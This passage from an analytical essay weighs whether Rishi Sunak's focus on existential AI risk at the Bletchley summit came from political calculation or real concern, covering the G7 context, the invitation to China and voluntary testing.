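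Joe White, Britain's technology envoy to the United States, told reporters just before Bletchley that the prime minister had focused on existential risk to avoid duplicating work in other forums, such as the G7. This explanation fits the sequence of events, since the G7 had taken up copyright and disinformation on 20 May, the EU was writing rules for products, and the Council of Europe was dealing with human rights. Even so, Chatham House's *The UK AI summit can succeed by generating momentum for effective governance* (2023) noted that some critics had seen the June announcement as adding one more process to a crowded field. White was defending the summit's narrow agenda when he spoke, and he may have been giving a tidy reason for a choice that Sunak had made on other grounds.

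Sunak also had safer themes available than extreme risk, and a leader who cared only about his image would probably have picked one. He could have held a summit on AI in medicine or science, where Britain had DeepMind and a strong research record. Talking about extinction exposed him to ridicule that those topics would not have. Martin quoted a newspaper headline about Sunak telling people not to be alarmist while admitting that AI could be as dangerous as nuclear war. Gill warned that it would not help Sunak's legacy if he later seemed to have over-reacted.

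Inviting China was another political risk. Sunak told Smith that leaving it out would have been "the path of least resistance", and that he discussed the question with Biden, the American secretary of state and the national security adviser. He wanted China there because it was the other superpower developing the technology, so any worldwide effort to manage the risks would need it. A Chinese signature also made the event look more important, but he could have expected trouble from his own party for seeking one.

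The accounts of private meetings point to real concern as well. According to TIME's two sources, Sunak pressed the executives about the danger after the photographs on 24 May, when he already had his publicity. Clifford recalled that Sunak believed he had limited time to act. These witnesses are mostly sympathetic to Sunak, but the political explanation relies largely on outsiders inferring his motives from his interests.

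Political advantage is most useful for explaining why Sunak did not go further. Tudorache complained that it made no sense to see a substantial risk from AI "and then you do nothing about it". That was unfair, given the testing institute, but Sunak did decline to put any legal duty on the companies. He told Smith that he had wanted to keep people safe without being so "heavy handed" that he held back growth. A summit and a voluntary testing scheme let him act on the warnings while telling investors that Britain was a good place to build AI.
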